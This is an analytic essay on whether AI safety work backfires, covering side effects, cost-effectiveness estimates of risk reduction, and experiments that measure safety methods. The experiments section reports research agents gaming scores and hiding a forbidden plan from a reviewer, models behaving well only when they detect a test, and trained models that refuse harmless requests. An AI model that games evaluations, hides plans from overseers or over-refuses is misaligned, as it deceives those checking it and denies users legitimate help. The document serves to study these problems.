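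Cowen himself warns that knowing which goals matter doesn't tell people how to reach them. He compares choosing a policy to betting on a roulette wheel that slightly favours the number two, where two is the best bet but still loses most of the time.

### Which effects average out?

Friederich takes a distinction between sensitive and insensitive causes from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward, and it helps to separate side effects that average out from those that don't. A causal link is sensitive if small changes in circumstances would break it, and insensitive if it holds in many different circumstances. A light switch turns on a lamp whatever the weather, and smoking causes lung cancer in people with very different genes and histories. Helping an old lady across the road might hold up traffic and so lead to the conception of a child called Max, but only because many other people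 were exactly where they were. Friederich considers it arbitrary to single out the help as the cause of Max's life, and thinks people can ignore such effects when deciding what to do.

There is also a statistical reason to ignore sensitive side effects, whose direction depends on countless details. Knowing what someone chose barely helps predict whether such an effect will be good or bad, and knowing how one turned out barely helps predict the next. These effects are therefore roughly independent and unbiased, as in the first row of the table. An insensitive effect comes from a mechanism that works in many places, so its results can easily be correlated or biased.

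The match isn't perfect. Friederich imagines Alice hurrying to catch a boat and reaching a fork with no signpost. Her choice of road reliably determines whether she catches the boat, so the causal link is insensitive. But like someone whose side effects have a correlation of 1 and no bias, she has an even chance of a bad result and no reason to prefer either option. Friederich thinks such cases are rare, because people who know of a dependable mechanism usually have some idea of which way it works.

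This is why Friederich expects side effects to be a problem for people who try to reduce existential risk. A medieval peasant had no dependable way to improve life a thousand years later. People today may have one, but their work can cause side effects just as dependably.

His most detailed example is research on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Researchers find out whether it is feasible and tell policymakers, who then plan it and carry it out. But once policymakers regard the technology as a real option, they may put less effort into cutting emissions, and the planet could end up warmer than if nobody had done the research. The particles would also change rainfall. These side effects don't depend on who is in office or when the results come out. Research that makes the technology look more promising could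 lead to more cooling, but it also makes it more tempting to put off cutting emissions, so the harm may grow with the benefit.

In Friederich's nuclear example, cutting a country's stockpile makes a first strike against it more tempting because it has fewer weapons to retaliate with. That temptation would exist in any serious crisis, so it wouldn't average out over many crises. Similarly, in the AI example, cautious developers who race harder against careless rivals are more likely to win, but everyone has less time to work out how to keep general AI aligned.

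He adds that studying more dangerous pathogens to prepare for pandemics can cause laboratory outbreaks or help people who want to build bioweapons. Even drawing attention to a neglected risk can give malicious people ideas. He finds it surprisingly hard to think of measures against existential risk that raise no such worries.

These harms have dependable mechanisms, so people can't assume that they will average out, but they may still be smaller than the benefits. Friederich chose his examples to illustrate backfire and didn't count how often it happens. For bednets, he cites a GiveWell analysis of insecticide resistance, damage to local markets for nets, unequal treatment within communities and the diversion of skilled workers. GiveWell concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits. Nobody can check geoengineering this way before using it, and Friederich suspects that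 even small trials could weaken the will to cut emissions.

### Which side effects of safety work share a cause?

The researcher can ask whether each side effect would probably still happen if another team did the same project a year later at a different company, and if so, whether it would move catastrophe risk in the same direction.

Most of the accidental effects of her working life fail the first question. Her commute delays strangers, and her trip to a conference changes who sits next to whom at dinner. One of these meetings might eventually matter a great deal, but she has no more reason to expect a bad result from going than from staying at home.

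Faster progress in capabilities passes the first question. If her test helps engineers make models more obedient, it will help them at many companies for the same reason. There might be a hundred small accelerations, but they share a cause and a direction, so it is more accurate to treat them as one side effect of uncertain size. If she thinks faster progress raises p, she has to subtract this side effect, even if the acceleration is unlikely. Greaves counts an effect as foreseeable whenever there is clear overall reason to think one option makes it more likely than another does, however small the probability.

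The careers of the people she draws into the field are partly independent, since illness, friendships and luck affect each person separately. But the same pay and prestige influence all of them. If most of the attractive jobs are at companies that build the most powerful systems, many of her recruits will end up there. It is much clearer that their careers are correlated than whether this raises or lowers p, which depends on what safety-minded staff do inside such companies.

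Many small effects also depend on the industry's reputation. Legislators, journalists and investors who hear about the test are likely to react in similar ways. They may all conclude that developers have the problem under control, or that models with hidden goals are a real danger. Helpful side effects can share a cause too. For example, if the test becomes a standard tool, every developer that adopts it might find problems the researcher never had in mind.

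Shared causes also limit what funders can gain by spreading their money across projects. Suppose they support 1,000 projects like hers, each with a benefit of 1 and 100 side effects of 0.1. If all 100,000 side effects are independent and unbiased, the benefits add up to 1,000 and the total side effect has a standard deviation of about 32, so there is almost no chance that the programme does net harm. If every pair of side effects has a correlation of 0.1, including pairs from different projects, the standard deviation is about 3,160. The chance of net harm is then about 38 per cent, the same as for one project.

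However, side effects that share a cause are much easier to study than many unrelated ones. If researchers test whether a safety method makes a few models more useful, they learn something about every company that might adopt the method.

### Effects nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni attributes to MacAskill and Soares the view that side effects nobody has thought of yet cancel in expectation. MacAskill's quoted remark concerns only butterfly effects on future births. Soares's remark covers unknown effects more generally, but only where there is no reason to think they make a given event more or less likely.

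DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the overall direction of the unknown effects doesn't make the good and bad ones balance exactly. He argues that when people discover a new consequence, they should also revise their beliefs about those still undiscovered, which breaks the symmetry between good and bad effects.

Suppose the researcher assumes that the unknown effects of her test balance out. A colleague then points out that developers could train a model on the published test until it passes, without removing its hidden goals. She should add this harm to her estimate. She has also learned something about the remaining unknown effects, but it isn't obvious what. People who overlooked this harm may have overlooked others like it. But critics of safety work look hard for harms, so perhaps more of the undiscovered effects are benefits. It would be a coincidence if these two considerations were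 equally strong. DiGiovanni also suspects that people are more likely to think of possibilities they find interesting, which would make the known effects an unrepresentative sample.

Robi Rahman called this "great news" in a comment under DiGiovanni's summary. He argued that if a discovery gives people information about the direction of bias in their estimates, they should correct the estimates and act on the new ones, and they are no longer clueless. DiGiovanni answered that the information suggests various directions and that the overall correction is ambiguous. He considers this fundamentally different from having no reason to correct anything.

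Rahman is right about any discovery with a clear direction. The researcher should include the harm her colleague pointed out. DiGiovanni is right that conflicting evidence is different from an absence of evidence. But even if a future discovery would break the symmetry, that doesn't make it wrong to assume symmetry now. Before a coin toss, 50 per cent is the right estimate of the probability of heads, even though everyone knows the result will move it to either 0 or 100. In the same way, the researcher can estimate the unknown effects at zero and expect to revise that estimate, provided the possible revisions average out to zero. This is close to what Soares says.

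DiGiovanni therefore needs to show that discoveries already made have broken the symmetry, and he claims they have. He thinks effective altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good or bad, and that they can't clearly infer from this record which way the next ones will point. If so, the researcher can't justify a 50–50 split by her ignorance alone. In the example with 100 side effects, she would have to explain why she prefers it to a 55–45 split, which would wipe out her benefit. Rahman would advise her to make the best estimate she can and act on it. DiGiovanni thinks any single estimate would be arbitrary, so they disagree about whether evidence this poor can support one.

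## Estimates of how much safety work lowers the risk

A best estimate of a safety project's total effect requires a figure for its direct effect. A few people have published such figures, but they guessed nearly all of the inputs, and their results differ by a factor of hundreds.

### The cost of reducing the risk

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) estimate how much $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on AI risk would reduce existential risk. They assume a probability of at least 0.1 per cent that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction in the coming century, and that the money would prevent at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or 10 in a million, which is one in a million for every $100 million spent.

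The 0.1 per cent figure has some evidence behind it, but only opinion. They cite a survey of 352 AI researchers and another of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks, both with a median estimate of 5 per cent. They think expert judgment generally falls between 1 and 10 per cent, and chose a much lower figure to be cautious. They give no source for the 1 per cent of catastrophes that the money would prevent, and admit there is "no hard quantitative evidence" to guide such estimates.

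Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for asteroids has a better basis than their estimate for AI. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on a survey that tracked over 90 per cent of the nearby asteroids at least 1 km across. The estimate still depends on the assumptions that a 10 km asteroid impact would have a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction and that a warning would reduce that chance by a twentieth. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that the survey reduced extinction risk by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100. Their figure for AI, which uses no measured inputs, is 10⁻¹² per $100, or 2,000 times as large.

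They convert this into lives saved by multiplying it by the expected number of future people. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, and they also try 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. Greaves had suggested about 10¹⁵ to Koehler and colleagues a few months earlier. With their three estimates, spending $100 on AI risk does as much good as saving a trillion, a million or 100 lives respectively, compared with 0.025 lives for $100 spent on bednets. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the same $100 saves 0.008 lives, about a third of the bednet figure. If the chance of catastrophe is also 5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, it saves 0.4 lives, 16 times the bednet figure.

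The estimate is also several years old. Greaves and MacAskill reported that the only major foundation focused on advanced AI was spending under $30 million a year on it, and that the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind were small. They call this neglect crucial to their argument. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) similarly describes the standard case for longtermism as a claim about the present marginal value of reducing a few risks. If funders take the best opportunities first, another $1 billion achieves less once the field has grown.

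### The risk averted by one career

The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates how much one person working on AI safety lowers the risk. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. The post's three models all assume that the existential risk from AI is above 20 per cent, and it describes them as "extremely naive and simple".

| Model | Main assumptions | Microdooms averted per career |
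|---|---|---:|
| Diminishing returns | 350 people work in the field now, and 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 percentage points | 49 |
| Unequal contributions | The current 350 people cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90 per cent of the good | 286 on average, 31 for the median person |
| Linear growth | Growing from 350 to 10,000 people cuts the risk by 10 points | 10 |

Among the inputs, only the current headcount is close to a measurement. The average of 286 microdooms per person is 10 percentage points divided by 350 people. The post concludes that one more career averts at least one microdoom in every model, but this agreement is weak evidence because every model assumes a reduction of 10 or 20 points. If growing to 10,000 people cut the risk by only 0.1 points, the linear model would give about 0.1 microdooms per additional career.

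In the diminishing-returns model, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce. The figure of 49 fits a total reduction of 20 × ln(*n*)/ln(100,000) percentage points for *n* people. This formula implies that the first 350 people have already cut the risk by about 10 points, half of what 100,000 people could do, but the post gives no evidence that they have.

These figures are far higher than Greaves and MacAskill's. If a career costs $10 million in salary and overheads, it lowers the risk by 0.1 microdooms at their rate and by about 500 times as much in the diminishing-returns model. Part of the gap comes from Greaves and MacAskill's deliberate caution, and the rest comes from different guesses about how much safety work achieves.

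Some readers of the post doubted that such calculations are useful. One pointed out that most research has little influence, that its influence usually fades, and that somebody else might have produced it later anyway. Another cited a 2011 essay by Holden Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, against taking expected-value estimates literally even when they are unbiased. This reader argued that estimates are difficult even in global health, where charities can check their results, so very high estimates for AI safety deserve more suspicion. This is a good reason to move an extreme estimate towards a more ordinary one, but it doesn't establish how far.

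### From the field to one person

Suppose the whole field lowers p, the probability of an AI catastrophe, by one percentage point over 10,000 person-years, for instance with 1,000 people working for ten years. The average effect of a person-year is

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001,

or one microdoom. Nobody could ever detect such a small change, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, it is worth 8,000 present lives in expectation.

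The alignment researcher with the job offer needs to know the marginal effect, or the difference one more person makes, which may be much smaller than the average. In the diminishing-returns model, the first 350 people average about 290 microdooms each, but the next person adds only 49. The researcher may also displace someone 80 per cent as good, in which case the project gains only a fifth of her output. And if a few people do most of the good, a typical recruit contributes much less than the average.

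The marginal effect can also be larger than the average effect. If a team has nearly finished a test but needs one more engineer to make it work on the largest models, that engineer may add most of the test's value.

Critics are right that one person changes the probability of catastrophe very little, but this isn't an objection by itself, because dividing both the field's benefit and its side effects by the number of person-years doesn't change their ratio. Suppose the side effects raise p by 0.4 percentage points over the same 10,000 person-years, or 0.4 microdooms per person-year. They are then 40 per cent of the benefit, both for the field and for the average person-year.

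The ratio of benefits to side effects can be different for the next person to join, because the two may not diminish at the same rate. Suppose everyone in the diminishing-returns model also accidentally adds 100 microdooms, perhaps by making AI models more useful to the companies that sell them. The first 350 people avert 290 microdooms each, so the field does much more good than harm. The next recruit averts only 49 while adding 100, so she does net harm.

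If the existence of a safety field makes the AI industry look respectable, most of the harm from this may already have happened, and one more researcher will add little to it. So even a reliable estimate of the field's total effect would not be enough to decide whether another researcher should join.

### A model that includes backfire

Greaves and MacAskill's calculation and the microdoom models leave out the chance that safety work does harm. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable causes, included it in its 2023 cross-cause cost-effectiveness model. The model runs 150,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range that the user can change. In each simulation a project can succeed, do nothing or backfire, and some backfires cause an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. By default, Rethink Priorities gives AI projects a "nontrivial" chance of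 raising the risk.

One forum user reported inputs from the model that give the project a 97.3 per cent chance of doing nothing. If it does something, it has a 70 per cent chance of lowering the risk and a 30 per cent chance of raising it. A backfire raises the risk by 30 per cent as much as a success lowers it. The chance of success is therefore 1.89 per cent and the chance of backfire is 0.81 per cent. If a success lowers the risk by R, the expected benefit is 0.0189R and the expected harm is 0.0081 × 0.3R, or about 0.0024R.

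With these inputs, the harm cancels 13 per cent of the benefit. A backfire would have to be 2.3 times as large as a success to cancel all of it. But the inputs are guesses, and it's unclear how they should vary between projects. In a discussion of *Rethink Priorities cross-cause cost-effectiveness model*, a reader noticed that a huge AI project in the model seemed more likely to fail than a small one, with the same chance of backfire if it failed. The reader expected a huge project to be less likely to do nothing, and more likely both to succeed and to backfire.

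When Rethink Priorities allowed for a very long future, the estimated value of reducing existential risk was positive in some runs and negative in others. Humanity spreads across the galaxy in only a few simulations, but these contain most of the value at stake, so the result of a run depends heavily on whether the project happens to succeed or backfire in those few. The average settles after billions of simulations, so the changes of sign don't mean the true expected value is close to zero.

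A more serious problem is that the model treats its inputs as independent. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity could colonise space quickly, their expected value might be "massively negative". This could happen even if the overall chance of backfire stayed the same, because the backfires would destroy more value than the successes saved.

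Rethink Priorities has a newer model, which it uses to advise donors and to divide the money in a fund it launched in May 2026. Its *How the Donor Compass model works* compares two attitudes to risk, using data from March 2026. A risk-neutral donor uses the ordinary expected value. An "upside skeptical" donor gives rapidly decreasing weight to simulated outcomes above the 97.5th percentile and ignores those above the 99.9th. The scores below are for a donor who cares only about humans and gives some weight to the far future.

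| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The AI fund's two scores imply that the best 2.5 per cent of outcomes contribute more than 2.7 × 10³¹ and that the other outcomes together produce a loss almost as large. Its positive risk-neutral score is the small difference between the two. Reducing the value of the best outcomes by 4 per cent would make that score negative, and even without the reduction it is only a tenth of the score for biosecurity.

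Rethink Priorities says the scores are negative because the model treats the most likely outcome as slightly harmful. But a project that usually does nothing can also have a negative score, because the sceptical donor discounts the best outcomes and gives the worst ones full weight. A negative score therefore doesn't imply that money for AI safety probably does harm. In the example from the 2023 model, successes happen only 1.89 per cent of the time, so all of them are among the best 2.5 per cent of outcomes. If the successes are equally large, the newer rule removes about 97 per cent of their value and leaves the harm untouched. The project's score becomes negative, although its expected benefit is nearly eight times its expected harm.

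Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes how much projects can reduce extinction risk as an uncertain assumption. It also says the model gives every project diminishing returns without distinguishing projects that become less likely to succeed from those that become more likely to backfire. In replies to questions about the new fund, Rethink Priorities staff said they were not yet including second-order effects. A donor can therefore use the model to calculate what a given chance of backfire implies, but needs other evidence to estimate that chance.

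### Disagreement about the baseline risk

The size of the direct effect also depends on how likely a catastrophe is without the work. *Quotes*, a collection of recent remarks about backfire, includes part of a November 2025 interview by the podcast host Robert Wiblin with Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Wiblin says that similarly well-informed people give probabilities from 0.1 to 50 per cent for a catastrophic loss of control over AI. He adds that discussion sometimes brings them closer but has not led to a common view. This range, which spans a factor of 500, is his impression and not a survey result. Greaves and MacAskill's cautious 0.1 per cent is at the bottom of it.

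Suppose 10,000 person-years of safety work remove 2 per cent of the baseline risk of catastrophe. If the baseline is 50 per cent, the risk falls by one percentage point, so each person-year averts one microdoom (a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe). If the baseline is 0.1 per cent, each person-year averts only 0.002 microdooms.

Some side effects shrink with the baseline risk, as the benefit does. If the work also speeds up AI and so raises the risk of losing control by 1 per cent of its baseline value, this cancels half the benefit at any baseline. Other side effects don't depend on that baseline. Wiblin's example is that many ways to prevent a loss of control put AI in fewer hands, which makes it easier for a small group to take too much power. If this adds 0.1 microdooms per person-year, the harm is a tenth of the benefit at a baseline of 50 per cent, equal to it at 5 per cent, and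 50 times as large at 0.1 per cent.

People who agree about every side effect of a project can still disagree about whether it does net harm if they estimate the risk it addresses differently. Wiblin argues, for example, that someone who puts the risk of losing control of AI at 50 per cent may reluctantly accept policies that concentrate power, while someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent will think those policies create much more risk than they remove.

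The assumption that safety work removes the same share of the risk at any baseline may be wrong. Someone might put the risk at 50 per cent because they think alignment is almost impossible. In that case extra work would remove a smaller share, though there would be more risk to remove. Someone else might put it at 0.1 per cent because they expect companies to solve the problem anyway for commercial reasons. Much of the field's work would then only replace work that companies would have done.

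### Thorstad's criticisms

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, is one of the best-known critics of these estimates. He previously worked at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford and edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. In *David Thorstad*, an interview by Pierson and Gibert, he says he doesn't think existential risk is very high or that the projects people fund to reduce it are particularly effective. When they do have an effect, he thinks it is often in the wrong direction. He also thinks longtermists overestimate the value of reducing existential risk. His three main objections concern population, the period over which people measure risk, and background risk.

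The objection about population is that estimates of the number of future people are often based on how many the Earth or the galaxy could support, while demographic projections are much lower. Greaves and MacAskill themselves cite a United Nations projection that the population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100, and mention that some writers expect a long decline afterwards.

Thorstad also distinguishes the risk in one period from the cumulative risk over humanity's whole future. A project today mainly affects the next few decades. Cutting the total risk over the next billion years by one percentage point is a far greater achievement than cutting the risk in those decades by the same amount, because humanity must then have at least a 1 per cent chance of surviving ten million centuries. That requires an average risk per century of not much more than one in two million. The same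 ambiguity affects microdooms. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that two people could agree on how much a project lowers the risk in a given period, yet credit it with microdooms that differ by a factor of 100, if one expects the dangerous period to be 100 times shorter.

Background risk is the danger that remains after the project is done. Suppose every century has a 10 per cent risk of extinction and 10 billion people live in each one. If humanity avoids extinction this century, it can expect to last about ten centuries in all, including this one. V, the value of the future if humanity avoids an AI catastrophe, is then about 10¹¹ lives instead of 10²⁴. At Greaves and MacAskill's rate, $100 spent on AI risk saves 0.1 lives. That is still four times the bednet figure, compared with 40 trillion times when V is 10²⁴ lives.

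If the risk is the same in every century, removing all of this century's risk adds only one century to humanity's expected future, whether the risk is 10 per cent or 50 per cent. A higher risk gives people more to prevent now, but it also means humanity will probably not last long afterwards.

Defenders usually reply with the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now and will fall much lower if humanity survives this period. Rethink Priorities largely assumes this in its model. Its staff say they did so partly to keep the calculation manageable and partly because the view is common in the field, and they acknowledge that the future might be quite different. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks the kind of evidence he admires in global health work.

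Greaves and MacAskill also reply that a small probability of a huge future is enough. On their figures, even a 0.01 per cent chance that humanity fills the Milky Way adds 10³² people to the expected total. They also argue that an AI's values might become locked in, which makes their case stronger for AI than for asteroids, since deflecting one asteroid does nothing about later dangers. But this replaces a guess about the size of the future with a guess about whether such an AI will exist and whether anyone can influence it. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* concludes that people who aren't very confident in any particular scenario can't be very confident in any particular estimate of the value of reducing existential risk.

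Thorstad's doubts about the level of risk and the quality of the work matter more to the comparison between direct effects and side effects than his three objections about the value of reducing risk. A smaller V lowers the value of intended and accidental changes in p by the same proportion, though it gives near-term side effects more relative weight. Thorstad believes that lobbying about existential risk caused a backlash against AI regulation in general, which left problems such as deepfake pornography and fraud without the rules they needed. These harms are negligible by comparison if 10²⁴ future people are at stake, because one microdoom is then worth 10¹⁸ lives. If 10¹¹ people are at stake, a microdoom is worth 100,000 lives, and the harms could outweigh one researcher's direct effect.

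## Experiments on what safety methods change besides their target

Laboratory experiments can measure both an intended effect and a side effect of the same safety method, whereas those estimates rest mostly on guesses. Researchers train one copy of a model with the method, leave another unchanged and give both the same tests. The results might show, for example, how much less the trained copy lies and how many more harmless requests it refuses.

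### Training against ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents to search for training methods that fix alignment failures. They chose ten failures, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the three authors work.

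Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method and trained a small model with it for about half an hour. It then received a score on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and tried something else. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

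To check for side effects, Chen and colleagues also tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. They rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at one of these.

Chen and colleagues found a more serious side effect when they ran the search for a week on two larger models, this time to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. An AI auditor held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained version and rated it on all ten. A version scores about 20 if it closes a fifth of the gap between the original behaviour and perfect behaviour on all ten. The easiest way to score well is to refuse more requests, so they also rated unnecessary refusals from 1 (none) to 10 and rejected versions that refused measurably more than the untrained model.

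On the smaller model, which has 32 billion parameters, 73 of 340 versions failed at least one check, and 69 of those refused too much. The table compares the best version that passed with the highest-scoring version that failed.

| | Best version that passed | Highest-scoring rejected version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overall safety score | 21.61 | 48.02 |
| Unnecessary refusals (untrained model: 1.011) | 1.047 | 1.871 |
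| Gap closed on help with harmful tasks | 9.4% | 43.2% |
| Gap closed on deception | 22.9% | 48.6% |
| Gap closed on sycophancy or delusion | 16.7% | 64.5% |
| Gap closed on child safety | 37.8% | 30.9% |

The rejected version did better on nine of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues don't claim 21.61 is a limit, since a longer search might find a method that improves safety without increasing refusals. On the larger model, the best version that passed scored 38.66, and the 12 rejected versions that scored higher all refused too much.

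Side effects on other safety behaviours were common but small. In the run with the smaller model, 135 of the 340 versions got worse at refusing to help with harmful tasks, but only two versions got significantly worse on any of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues also rejected versions that showed more awareness of being tested, because a model that detects a test could behave well only during the test. Their auditor looked for signs of this awareness in the conversation, so a model that detected the test without showing it would pass this check.

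These results show that training can reduce several failures without large measured side effects. They don't show that the side effects of safety methods are usually small, because Chen and colleagues chose which methods to report partly by whether they passed the checks. Passing also means only that the tests found no clear harm. For example, the winning version's refusal rating is slightly above the untrained model's, and its margin of error only just reaches the permitted level.

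Unnecessary refusals are also an odd side effect to compare with a catastrophe. They make a model less helpful to users, which is a loss of near-term value, and they affect p mainly by making companies less willing to adopt the method. The side effect that critics fear most is faster progress in capabilities, but a method that made the model more capable would have passed this experiment's capability tests, which disqualified methods only for making it less capable.

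### What automation does to the balance

The same experiment raises a different worry about capabilities, because the agents were good at research. Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison was biased towards the agents, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. But an agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

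In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on the alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Little in this procedure is specific to safety. The agents read papers, write training code, run it and try to raise a score. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks with programming benchmarks, much the same system could search for ways to make models better at programming. It might work better, since Chen and colleagues expect feedback on capabilities to be easier to get. Their tests take minutes, but some alignment failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. They worry that alignment could therefore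 improve more slowly than capabilities.

How much of this counts as a side effect of the experiment depends on what companies would have done without it. They have obvious commercial reasons to automate capabilities research, but much weaker ones to automate work on deception. So the experiment may have changed the prospects for automated safety research more than those for automated AI research in general. Neither change can be measured from the experiment.

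Automated safety research could also backfire by producing false confidence. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that this could happen even if the AI agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. Parts of alignment research have no clear test of success, so people and AI agents may overlook the same systematic errors. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next system when they hadn't.

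Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing failures that benchmarks can already measure, though they still caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model to get a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. They could catch the cheating because the rules were explicit, and rules are less explicit in the research that worries Bowkis.

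### The balance as a test of research

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest judging safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and capabilities. An experiment based on their proposal would measure how much a method advances its safety goal and whether anyone could use it to make models generally more capable. They call these unwanted gains "capabilities externalities".

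Their examples show how work meant to improve safety can also improve capabilities. Making a model more truthful can mean making it more honest, but it can also mean making it more accurate, which capabilities researchers already want. Training on human preferences, which became famous with ChatGPT, can make a model more capable because "users prefer smarter models". By contrast, they show that some methods make a model better at detecting unusual inputs without making it much better at classifying ordinary images.

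Hendrycks and Mazeika express the balance between safety and capability gains as a ratio, but a ratio isn't enough to tell whether a method lowers p. Suppose method A raises a safety score by 10 points and a capability score by 1, while method B raises them by 2 and 0.1. B has the better ratio, 20 to 1 against 10 to 1. If each point of capability cancels 5 points of safety, A has the larger net gain, 5 points against 1.5. If it cancels 12, A has a net loss of 2 points and B has a net gain of 0.8. Nobody knows how much safety a point of capability cancels, and Hendrycks and Mazeika say that greater capabilities can help or harm safety. Their stricter suggestion, to choose methods that leave general capabilities roughly unchanged, mostly avoids the problem.

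Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many other problems are available, and that plenty of people are already advancing capabilities. This is a good reason not to do capabilities work on purpose. But if so many people are already advancing capabilities, a safety researcher's accidental contribution may be small compared with theirs, as Christiano argued.

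They also consider the objection that safety work makes people feel safe and so leads companies to release models earlier. They reply that many companies don't have a safety team, but that the field should watch for false confidence in the future. That reply is weaker for companies that have a safety team and advertise its results. Measuring a model's capabilities wouldn't reveal this side effect.

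### Do safety benchmarks measure capabilities?

The proposal also needs safety scores that measure something other than capabilities. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), including Hendrycks and Mazeika, tested whether common safety benchmarks do this. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and put every benchmark on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most, to give each model a single capabilities score. This score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking.

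Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
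| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so the first three safety benchmarks were as closely tied to capabilities as ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track capabilities. A company could improve its scores on these by training a bigger model and then present the higher scores as progress in safety, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

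Ren and colleagues compared different models and didn't apply a safety method to any of them, so their finding isn't evidence that half of safety research speeds up AI. A method could improve a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable, even though scores and capabilities usually rise together across models. They make a similar point about the Brier score, a measure of how good a model's probability estimates are. It closely tracks accuracy across models but can still be useful for comparing methods on a single model. The correlations still give researchers a reason to distrust a rising safety score when the model has also become more capable.

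Their models are now old, and later results are more mixed. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others in their own category, though the correlation with capabilities was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main results held for models released both before and after October 2024. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, as in the experiment with automated researchers.

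Correlations can change greatly with the choice of models and scoring rules, as *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found for AI agents. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether records of an agent's actions are safe or unsafe. The share of safe records that a model recognised correlated with general knowledge at 0.85 among the first nine models, but at only 0.16 among 20. With a score that gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records, the correlation among the 20 was 0.71. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether models choose to use dangerous capabilities, found only a weak relation between that tendency and general capability.

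The "around half" figure therefore describes one set of benchmarks and models in 2024. It is too unstable to use as an estimate of how much of today's safety work advances capabilities.

### From a test score to a catastrophe

Even a perfect benchmark measures a model's behaviour in a test, and turning that into a change in p takes several more steps. Suppose deceptive AI systems account for 2 percentage points of p, and a training method removes a fifth of a model's deception in tests. The developer of the dangerous system has a 10 per cent chance of using the method. If it does, there is a 10 per cent chance that the method cuts the risk from deception by the same fifth, and otherwise it does nothing. The method then lowers p by

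0.02 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00004,

or 40 in a million. If each 10 per cent chance were 1 per cent, the reduction would be 0.4 in a million. The experiment supplies only the 0.2. Even that figure may not carry over to the risk, since a powerful system might need to deceive its developers only once.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for how models behave in use, and they didn't check whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks. Experimenters could partly address these limitations by retesting the same models after such training or by observing them in real use.

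Side effects on capabilities need a similar calculation. A researcher can measure whether a safety method makes a model better at programming, but would then have to estimate how much sooner dangerous systems would arrive as a result and how much the lost time adds to p. Finding no change would still be useful. If the alignment researcher's test for hidden goals did not help engineers make more capable models, she could worry less about that route to harm.

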